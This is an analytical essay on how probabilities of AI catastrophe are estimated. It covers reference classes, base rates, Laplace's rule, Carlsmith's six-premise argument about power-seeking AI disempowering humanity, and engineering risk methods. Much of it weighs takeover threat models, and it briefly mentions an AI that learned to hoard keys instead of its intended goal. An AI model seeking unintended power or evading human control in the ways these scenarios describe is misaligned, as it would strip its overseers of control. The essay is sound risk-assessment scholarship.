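The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866. Any single thing has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. For example, John Smith, a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, wants to know his chance of living to 61. An insurer can calculate the share of 50-year-old Englishmen who reach that age, or the share of people with tuberculosis who do. The two shares will differ, but both are facts, and Smith belongs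 to both groups.

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule works well when one class contains the other, as Englishmen include Englishmen with tuberculosis, but it fails when the classes only partly overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, retell a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is both a Canadian and a former scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as a spectator, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a former scout. The narrowest class, Canadian former scouts, contains only Alfred, so it provides no statistics for estimating that chance.

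(Taken literally, these numbers do settle the case. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so someone must be both, and that can only be Alfred. With eleven payers the puzzle works as intended.)

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that everyone has this problem, including people who don't define probability as a frequency. If probability is defined by counting equally possible cases, someone has to decide which cases are equally possible. If it is a set-up's physical tendency to produce an outcome, someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up. If it is the support that evidence gives to a claim, it changes with the evidence and with the language used to describe it.

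The most important reading of p(doom) is as a degree of belief. On this reading, a person can believe anything at 10% without a reference class, so long as their beliefs are consistent, but consistency alone is no guide to what to believe. If beliefs should also follow known frequencies, the theory has to specify which frequencies, and that requires choosing a reference class. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point, that calling a probability a credence leaves open which facts about the world should constrain it.

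Hájek's own solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. There is a probability that Smith reaches 61 given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but there need not be an unconditional probability that he reaches 61. This view is coherent, but it gives little help to someone in Smith's position who wants to know how likely he is to reach 61.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that there is no single right reference class to find, because every probability is the output of a prediction method. The method reduces a situation to a few features, then turns those features into a number. Doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably by treating her as a woman with a certain gene mutation and looking up how often such women get the disease. Another method could have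 given a different number, and on this view neither would be her true risk, because no true risk exists. Höltgen says people should choose a method that is calibrated on the events they care about, meaning that its probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. For example, about 60 of every 100 events forecast at 60% should happen.

I think Höltgen's account is right about rain and mortality tables, where there are many events to add up, but it helps less with AI catastrophe. A single forecast of 10% can't be calibrated in his sense, because the event happens either once or not at all, and neither one nor zero equals 0.1. Höltgen accepts that calibration is too much to hope for with a few very grave events, and he describes the deepest kind of uncertainty as the absence of any trusted prediction method. This fairly describes AI catastrophe, so his account restates the reference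 class problem without solving it.

Roth and Tolbert reach a compatible result from machine learning. Suppose two models predict which of a hospital's patients will be readmitted, and they disagree about thousands of them. Those patients form a reference class. The hospital can check how many were readmitted, show that at least one model is wrong about them, and correct it. Repeating this removes most of the disagreement. If the models disagree about only one patient, the hospital has no group to average over, so the disagreement may never be resolved.

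### From coin tosses to the euro, and the asteroid exception

Choosing a reference class is harder for some predictions than for others. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor arrange predictions by how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are easy because the next toss works just like the earlier ones. Car insurance is harder because an insurer can group drivers by city, age or type of car, and the resulting estimates might differ by 20%, though an insurer can tolerate that.

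Finding a reference class is much harder for a country leaving the euro. No country had ever left when Greece seemed about to in 2015. The psychologist Tetlock replied that the event still belonged to several classes: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Forecasters can count the cases in each class, though the classes will give different rates. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI catastrophe far harder still, because nobody has yet built a superintelligent AI, so there are no past cases of losing control of one.

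Rarity alone is not what makes the estimate hard. No human has ever seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten the species, yet the probability of one is fairly well known. Scientists have records of thousands of small impacts, and the frequency falls in a regular way as the energy rises. They can extend that relation to sizes nobody has observed, and use physics to estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. They can also look at the sky. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes figures from the philosopher Toby Ord for asteroids more than 10 kilometers across. The chance of an impact is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century but 1 in 150 million in this one, because astronomers have tracked down nearly all the large asteroids that come near us. (Freitas-Groff lists these as yearly rates, which must be a slip. At 1 in 1.5 million a year, an impact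 like the one that ended the dinosaurs would come every 1.5 million years.)

The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that even for an asteroid strike, nobody has comparable data on whether humanity would manage to deflect the asteroid.

Data on terrorist attacks are plentiful, but there is no physics to guide extrapolation from them to human extinction. Researchers collected more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of deaths followed a power law, in which larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate. By extending this pattern to the whole human population, titotal got a probability of extinction by terrorist attack of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The data cover about three powers of ten in deaths, and reaching extinction means extrapolating over another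 seven. The exponent, which sets how quickly larger attacks become rarer, also varied from 1.5 to 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, the estimates from those two exponents differ by a factor of about 30 billion.

There is neither the physics nor the data to estimate AI risk this way. When Freitas-Groff tried with a database of AI incidents, he found at most a few dozen in which people had died. He fitted several standard curves to them, but none passed a goodness-of-fit test. The implied yearly chance of AI killing eight billion people ranged from zero to about 1 in 10,000, depending on the curve. Even a good fit would not have helped much, because those deaths came from present systems and the worry is about future ones.

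### The candidate classes

Freitas-Groff's 2023 exercise, which he calls rough and non-academic, is useful because it puts numbers on nearly every reference class that people propose. For each class, he used the frequency of the outcome as a prior, a starting estimate to adjust in light of arguments. His priors for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

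The individual benchmarks that go into those priors spread even wider. These are his fifty-year figures:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 1 in 5 billion | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
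| Other proposed causes of human extinction | close to 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The product class is only loosely comparable to AI catastrophe. Its highest figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, and its lowest is a rough estimate of the chance of dying from recalled meat. Freitas-Groff himself thinks little of this class, and the debate is about other ones.

**Species extinctions.** According to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, roughly a third of all mammal species died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate. Large animals did worst, losing about half their species after humans arrived. Losses were four to six times heavier in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, than in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside them for longer. People who expect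 AI to arrive suddenly see this difference as a bad sign.

The class gives less reason to expect extinction when it includes other species. Most predators never wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defenses and because a predator that eats nearly all its food starves. Humans were unusual because they could live on many kinds of food while hunting one kind to extinction. Climate change also contributed to the losses, and probably caused most of them in Eurasia. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's objection that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The evidence that "the cleverer species wins" therefore comes largely from humans, and its relevance depends on whether AI would resemble humans in the ways that mattered.

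Conquest, in which a more capable group displaces a weaker one, looks like a closer comparison because both sides are human and one has better technology and organization. But in the Americas, diseases that the conquerors carried caused many of the deaths, and AI has no obvious counterpart. Conquered peoples also often survived under foreign rule, so conquest may be a better model of lost control than of extinction. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of minority languages but decided against it because much of it reflects assimilation rather than death.

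He did use governments and corporations, on the theory that an organization of thousands of people is in some sense smarter than any one of them. His benchmarks for their share of resources run from about 5% to 50%. From this and other classes, he estimates that AI might come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's resources. This estimate surprised him, and it is well above his figures for extinction. But it measures a share of resources rather than a probability, and governments, unlike AI, are made of people, who can vote or rebel. An AI that ran half the economy under human instruction would count toward his share without being a catastrophe.

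**Economic revolutions.** Farming and industry each changed how nearly everyone lived, and neither ended humanity. With only two cases and no extinction, they are better evidence of how much AI might change than of the risk of extinction. They also raise the question of whether to measure risk by years or by economic growth. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if risk follows growth, a modern decade should count for far more than a medieval one. *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* raises this possibility but treats it as doubtful, because disasters don't seem to have become more frequent as growth sped up.

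**Mass deaths.** The same essay counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the fitted rate is about 0.2% a year, which implies a roughly 14% chance of one by 2100 from any cause. LEAP's experts gave 2% to 10% for AI alone by the same date, so the estimates are of roughly the same order of magnitude.

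All 11 events in this class were epidemics, wars or famines. None was a technological accident, so a forecaster who uses the class for AI is applying the rate of one kind of event to another. The class also can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction. In the fitted pattern, events that kill ten times the share of people are ten times rarer, so an event that killed everyone would happen about once every 5,000 years. Modern humans have survived for around 200,000 years, so the pattern must fail somewhere above 10% of the population killed, but the data don't show where. From the historical record, the essay estimates a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. It then adds 10 percentage points for AI, so most of the forecast comes from an argument about AI rather than from the base rate.

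**Past technologies** seem the most natural class, because AI is a technology. By the essay's way of counting, none of the many technologies people have invented has killed even 1% of humanity within a decade. But most of them, from the plough to the refrigerator, had no conceivable way of doing so. The essay suggests looking only at technologies that share features with past causes of mass death, such as the ability to copy themselves, adapt and coordinate. AI has these features, and almost no earlier technology does. Narrowing the class this way, as Reichenbach advised, leaves AI in Alfred's position, alone in the only group that fits.

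### What drives the spread

Freitas-Groff's range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, spans a factor of nearly 1,700, mostly because of a few decisions that data could not settle.

One is how many intelligent species to count. He starts from the 50% of large animal species that disappeared after humans arrived, but also considers dividing that by eight, because there are eight species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. That gives 6.25%, while dividing by the 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three estimates use the same extinctions and differ only in whether they count AI as another human, great ape or primate.

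The prior also depends on whether time is measured in years or in computation. Humans took tens of thousands of years to do their damage. If AI moves at the same pace, almost none of its damage would fall within fifty years, and the prior is close to zero. If computation is the right unit, AI could fit the equivalent of all human history into fifty years, and the full rate applies. Freitas-Groff gives the two measures equal weight, reflecting his uncertainty about which is right. Half of the weight therefore rests on an assumption about the speed of future AI, which is one of the things the forecast was supposed to estimate.

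Then there is the averaging. The ordinary mean of his classes is about 3.8% over fifty years. The geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers together and takes a root, is about 0.03%. An example shows why they differ so much. The ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, close to half the larger number. Their geometric mean is 0.1%. One treats the low estimate as nearly irrelevant, and the other lets it pull the answer down a long way. (A single estimate of zero would drag the geometric mean to zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest value. That is one more choice.)

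Finally, he has to decide what counts as one invention. His results imply that he estimated the probability of extinction within ten years of a threatening invention by counting about 91 inventions, or ten if he grouped similar ones together. From a record with no catastrophes, the first count gives a probability of 0.5% and the second gives 4.5%.

### Inference from a clean record

It is wrong to infer a probability of zero from zero events. Someone who has flown five times without crashing has not learned that planes never crash. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Assume at the start that every possible rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. After s events in n trials, the probability of an event on the next trial is

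(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After n trials with no events, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of an event on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If ten threatening inventions have not caused an extinction, the probability that the next one will is 1/12, or 8.3%. After 91 such inventions, it is 1/93, or 1.1%. Freitas-Groff starts from a slightly different assumption, which puts more weight on very low and very high rates. His formula is 1/(2n + 2), so his figures are about half as large.

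The "rule of three" gives an upper limit on the chance of disaster rather than a best guess. If each trial has a chance p of disaster, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% gives p of roughly 3/n. For 91 inventions the limit is 3.3%. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. For ten inventions the rule gives 30%, and the exact limit is 26%. Freitas-Groff uses a stricter standard of 99% rather than 95%, and gets limits of 4.9% for 91 inventions and 37% for ten. A clean record is therefore fairly informative only when it is long.

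The field of AI got its name in 1956, and about 70 years have passed since then without an AI catastrophe. From that record, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, for a catastrophe next year and 10/81, or 12%, for at least one in the next ten years.

That is close to Hubinger's estimate, but the match is weak support for it. The same calculation gives a 15% chance that pocket calculators, which have been around for about 55 years, will cause a catastrophe in the coming decade. Laplace's rule starts by treating a 90% yearly risk as just as plausible as a 1% one, which is absurd for calculators, and 55 years without a catastrophe are too few to correct for that. The result also depends on the start date. The ten-year figure for AI is 40% if we count from 2012, when the current boom in neural networks began, and 0.005% if we count all 200,000 years of human existence. The rule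 of three has the advantage of giving an upper limit rather than a best guess. After 70 years without a catastrophe, that limit is about 4% a year, or 35% over a decade, which is consistent with nearly all but the most extreme estimates.

Both rules also assume that the risk is the same in every trial, which is the assumption people have most reason to doubt for AI, since the systems get more capable every year. Suppose the risk doubles annually and reached 0.5% last year. The total risk over all the years so far was then about 1%, so there was a 99% chance of getting through those seventy years without a catastrophe. The next five years carry risks of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, which together give a 28% chance of catastrophe. If AI were perfectly safe, seventy years without a catastrophe would be certain. Someone who began by thinking these two cases equally probable should therefore now give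 the safe one a probability of only 50.25%.

Projecting from a past record can also overestimate risk. Flying became much safer as engineers learned from crashes, so extending the early record forward would have exaggerated the danger. Nobody can tell from a clean record whether the risk is rising or falling.

Extinction risk is also hard to estimate from history because only survivors can keep the record. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 50% chance of extinction every century, about one would still have people on it after ten centuries. If its historians applied Laplace's rule to those ten centuries without an extinction, they would put the risk for the next century at 8%, although it would still be 50%. Survivors would find the same extinction-free record at any level of risk.

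For natural risks, we can compare our own survival record with the records of other species, which don't depend on our having survived. Freitas-Groff lists Ord's estimates of the yearly extinction rate from several sources. They are about 1 in 400,000 based on our own record, 1 in 200,000 based on the Neanderthals' and 1 in a million based on a typical mammal's. These estimates are close enough to suggest that humans have not merely been very lucky. No such comparison is possible for AI, since we know of no other species that has built one. Our survival also biases the record less for smaller disasters. If an AI had killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors would know about it, so the absence of such an event is real evidence about the risk, though the risk may be changing.

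### Tetlock's defense and its limits

Tetlock argues for reference classes because the best forecasters usually start with a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case, even when the event seems to have no precedent. He extends this to surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Every event looks unique to people who know its details, and they are tempted to tell vivid stories that are nearly always too specific to be probable. Starting from a count of past cases helps them resist this. The resulting number may be unintuitive, but that doesn't make it wrong.

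Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics. But they object that human extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than the Soviet collapse was, and that we can't learn from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In a new introduction to their essay, which they reposted in 2026, they judge that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

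"Reference class tennis" is a dispute in which each side keeps countering the other with a different reference class. Freitas-Groff admits that AI has many candidate classes but still thinks comparing them is useful, because some are more plausible than others and the comparison shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. In his exercise, only the class of animals that humans wiped out gave an extinction probability well above the low double digits. Anyone who is nearly certain of doom therefore needs either that class or an argument that goes beyond all the classes.

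I find this persuasive, and it means that Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say the classes tell us nothing. The chimpanzees and mice are a real problem for the claim that greater intelligence always brings control over weaker species, and the large animals of Australia are a problem for the claim that nothing like this has ever happened. But testing a general claim against history is different from estimating a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about estimating one. For the euro, Tetlock's classes had members to count, and a forecaster could find out within a few years whether the adjustments had been sensible. For AI, the starting points differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and no outcome has yet shown which was closer.

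Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting his priors by multiplying the odds by how strongly the arguments favor one outcome over the other. Reaching Hubinger's 10% from a prior of 1 in 10,000 requires arguments that multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 1,100, while reaching it from 1 in 6 requires arguments that cut the odds nearly in half. Two people can therefore agree on 10% even if one thinks the specific arguments about AI overwhelmingly favor catastrophe and the other thinks they are mildly reassuring.

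## Estimates built from arguments and causal models

Forecasters who can't agree on a base rate can still break the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply them. For example, a traveler with a connecting flight might put the chance of landing late at 30% and the chance of missing the connection after a late landing at 50%, which makes the chance of getting stranded this way 15%. The 50% has to be conditional on landing late, because a traveler who lands on time rarely misses the connection. An airline's records could supply both numbers. Nobody has such records for the steps toward an AI catastrophe, so the estimate depends on what forecasters use instead.

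### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind while working at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Some of these systems would then seek power that nobody meant them to have, and humanity would permanently lose control. He divides this scenario into six premises, all to be met by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true.

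| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that wouldn't seek unintended power are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
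| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit every premise. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. In a note added in May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the individual premises.

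Raising each of the first five figures by about a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%, doubles the total. If all five rise by ten percentage points, the total is 12%, and if all five fall by ten, it is 1.8%. Shifts of twenty points give totals from 0.5% to 25%. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

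Carlsmith's inputs are his own judgments. He based the first on his forecast of AI progress, which drew on colleagues' research and on expert opinion. Most of the others follow long discussions of what could go right or wrong, but those discussions don't show why an estimate should be 40% rather than 30% or 55%. He writes of the 95%, "I haven't thought about this one very much." The product of the six probabilities is also subjective, and Carlsmith asks readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative.

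What the decomposition does well is locate a disagreement. Carlsmith also wrote a version with three premises, to which he gave 65% (dangerous systems become possible), 35% (safe ones are much harder to build) and 20% (the deployed ones disempower humanity). That again makes about 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction by AI. His total is 17 times Carlsmith's, but their difference over whether the technology arrives by 2070 accounts for a factor of only 1.3. The difficulty of building safe systems contributes a factor of 2.7, and what happens after deployment contributes 4.8. Two people who had only swapped totals could easily have spent the afternoon arguing about timelines. (Some of the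 gap may be verbal, since Soares used his own idea of a dangerous system and not Carlsmith's definition.)

Separate premises also let critics challenge specific parts of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) challenges the support for the third and fourth premises, which comes largely from instrumental convergence. He grants that power would help with many goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that a system would pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal, such as one that hoarded keys instead of opening chests, mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of the misalignment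 the argument requires.

If Thorstad persuaded a reader to halve both figures, the total would be 1.3%. His distinction between finding power useful and seizing it is good, but some of his evidence is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an older model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognize a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act while pursuing its own goal.

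### How the number of steps affects the total

Carlsmith worried that his method would push the answer down. People are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. If a forecaster assigns 90% to each step leading to an inevitable event, the event gets a probability of 59% with five steps, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy, and suspects that it made even his own 77% too low.

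The bias reverses when the chain ends in survival. Someone who lists five things that must all go right, and gives each an 80% chance, will put the chance of survival at 33%. Neither approach is a mistake, so a forecaster can make catastrophe seem more or less likely by choosing which outcome to describe in detail.

Forecasters can also find it hard to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and that three safeguards stand between it and disaster. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing in a careless world and a 10% chance in a careful one. Averaged over both worlds, each has a 50% chance of failing, and a forecaster who multiplies those averages gets 12.5%. The right answer is 36.5%, because if the first safeguard fails, the world is probably careless and the others will probably fail too. Grossi (2025),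 in *What are the odds?*, makes a similar point about "Swiss cheese" models, in which disaster occurs only if the holes in several layers of protection line up. Grossi argues that the structural relationships between layers make the probability of doom higher than it may first appear to someone who knows nothing about the layers and treats even odds on each as the neutral choice.

To check for these biases, Carlsmith compared his six-premise argument with the three-premise version and with versions phrased in terms of things going well. All gave a risk of about 5%, but this agreement is less reassuring because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions. He also notes that an argument with fewer premises can hide conditions that must all hold.

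Multiplying uncertain numbers also makes the result lopsided. Suppose each of Carlsmith's first five figures is equally likely to be twenty percentage points too high or too low. Of the 32 possible combinations, half give a total below 3%, while four give more than 13%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow argues that this kind of lopsidedness makes averages misleading. His best estimate is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the risk is under 3%. But the lopsidedness doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe for someone who can't tell which combination is correct. The average over all 32 is still 5.1%, because the few high totals offset the many low ones.

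### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can also fail as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's figure assumes that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that readers need is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

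Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the probability of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The first term of the formula contributes almost exactly one in a billion. The second contributes one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

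Of the formula's two new inputs, the chance of a flaw has at least some data behind it. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every thousand if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is presumably higher. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, even though the staff had strong reasons to calculate it correctly.

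Estimators have no data on the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails. Raising that input from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the total to one in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion. The total therefore depends almost entirely on this input, which is the hardest to estimate.

Ord and colleagues sort mistakes by whether they lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physics did not yet include radioactivity, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to an error of calculation, when one piece of software used imperial units and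 another used metric.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An earlier American accelerator had raised a similar fear about strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched. Physicists had calculated the chance of that disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there was a 0.3% chance that at least one was wrong. It did contain an error, which was to ignore the fact that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. The accelerator ran for five years before two researchers noticed. Their corrected limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

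Physicists offered three arguments in sequence for the new collider's safety. Any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would also have to lose their electric charge to be dangerous, which known physics suggests they couldn't do. If they lost it anyway, either they would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or black holes like them would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each later argument covers the case in which the previous one fails.

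Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report was not enough to settle the question, though they did not conclude that the collider was dangerous. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of disaster had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case was only one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered a reason to believe that it was.

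For AI risk, the formula changes extreme estimates the most. If a skeptic argues that the risk is one in a million, but the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 1%, the total risk is about 0.1%, a thousand times higher. The same correction applies to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy puts p(doom) at 99.99%, leaving a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival. If his argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 10%, the chance of survival is about 0.9%, roughly ninety times his figure.

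Adjusting for the chance that an argument is unsound helps little when the estimate is in the middle of the range. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound, his 5% estimate becomes 3.5% if the risk in that case is zero, and 9.5% if it is 20%. He had already tried to allow for this informally. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he knew that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI.

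### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers have split disasters into steps for decades, with better inputs than are available for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the first large-scale example as the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975 and which combined two kinds of diagram.

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backward to its causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses cooling if both its pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, and the power supply has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of causes that must occur together, so the chance of losing both pumps is 1 in 10,000. The analyst then adds the chance of a power failure, because either cause is enough, and gets about a 0.11% chance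 of losing cooling. Adding is approximately right when the probabilities are small.

An event tree starts with an initial failure and traces what could follow. If a pipe bursts once every 1,000 years, cooling then fails 0.11% of the time, and the containment building fails in a tenth of those cases, the probability of a radiation release is about 1 in 9 million per year.

Multiplying the pump figures assumes that the pumps fail independently. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a flood disables both pumps, the chance of losing cooling rises from 0.11% to about 0.6%. An analyst who thinks of the flood can add a branch for it, but overlooking it in effect gives it a probability of zero, and better pump data won't correct that. The missing lithium-7 reaction at Castle Bravo was an omission of this kind.

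The method therefore suits machines whose parts people understand and whose failures they can list in advance. Records of past failures can supply many of the numbers for those parts. Jackson and colleagues argue that it suits AI systems poorly because they can do an open-ended range of things in settings nobody specified. Language models can also fail in ways that conceal the error, unlike a pump that has stopped.

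*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes pathways to catastrophe and the barriers to it, but assigns no probabilities. It rejects any universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access, because the routes to disaster differ. For example, a person can do great harm with a system that has almost no autonomy, so a low score for autonomy shouldn't shrink the whole risk. Regulators can use this approach to see which barriers deserve attention, but not to judge whether a risk is one in ten or one in a million.

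### Adapting the methods to AI

Other researchers have tried to keep numerical estimates. The scenario-based method that Malcolm Murray and colleagues published in 2025 is the closest to engineering practice. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts choose a concrete scenario, such as a type of cyberattack, and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They first use historical data to estimate these figures without AI, then estimate how much AI changes each one. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success causes $5 million in damage. The expected annual loss is $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $225 million. The actual method uses a range for each input and draws from those ranges at random many times to produce a range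 for the total.

Estimates of AI's contribution start from measured scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Experts then judge what those scores imply about real crime, and their judgments supply the probabilities used in the causal model. In one of the studies, cybersecurity experts looked at a hacking exercise and assumed it was the hardest one a given AI system could solve. They then estimated the chance that someone with access to that system would succeed in developing malware, compared with a 25% chance without it.

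*Bayesian networks* are better at handling steps that depend on each other. A network is a diagram of linked factors, with a table for each factor giving its probability under every combination of the factors that influence it. Suppose analysts think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system can write working attack code. An attack has a 30% chance of success if the system can write the code and a 5% chance if it can't, so the overall chance is 7.5%. The system then passes a test that capable systems pass 90% of the time and incapable ones 20% of the time. Updating the network with this result raises the probability that the system is capable to 33% and the chance of a successful attack to 13%.

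Krystal Jackson and a partly different team have proposed such a network for judging when AI-enabled cyberattacks cross a limit that should trigger a government response. The tables would be hard to fill. A factor with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 rows, far more than anyone has data for, so experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent how attackers and defenders constantly react to each other.

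Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues assign risks to bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Their assessors work through a fixed list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths from these to harms and record the assumptions behind each rating. The list makes assessors less likely to consider only widely discussed scenarios, but they still rate the risks by judgment, guided by standard scales. Bands suggest less precision than a figure like 21.5%, but they widen quickly when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If two steps each fall between 1% and 10%, their product is between 0.01% and 1%. With six such steps, the highest possible product is a million times the lowest.

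None of these methods can estimate the probability of a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined yet. To address the last category, it proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI disasters, which moves events from the unimagined category to the imagined one. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would estimate the probability and cost of the disaster in each story, and the two teams would repeat the process indefinitely.

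Carpenter and colleagues take as their precedent a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the wind speed and the amount of cesium. The exercise shows that insurers can estimate the losses from a disaster that has never happened, but they were told to assume the bomb had gone off, so they didn't have to estimate how likely that was. Carpenter and colleagues would also ask underwriters how likely an AI catastrophe is, and underwriters have no claims data on AI catastrophes that would make their guesses better than other people's.

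A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is, so Carpenter and colleagues want the storytellers and the underwriters to stay independent of each other. They expect the process to restrain pessimism as well as complacency, because an implausible story is easier to recognize when every step is spelled out.

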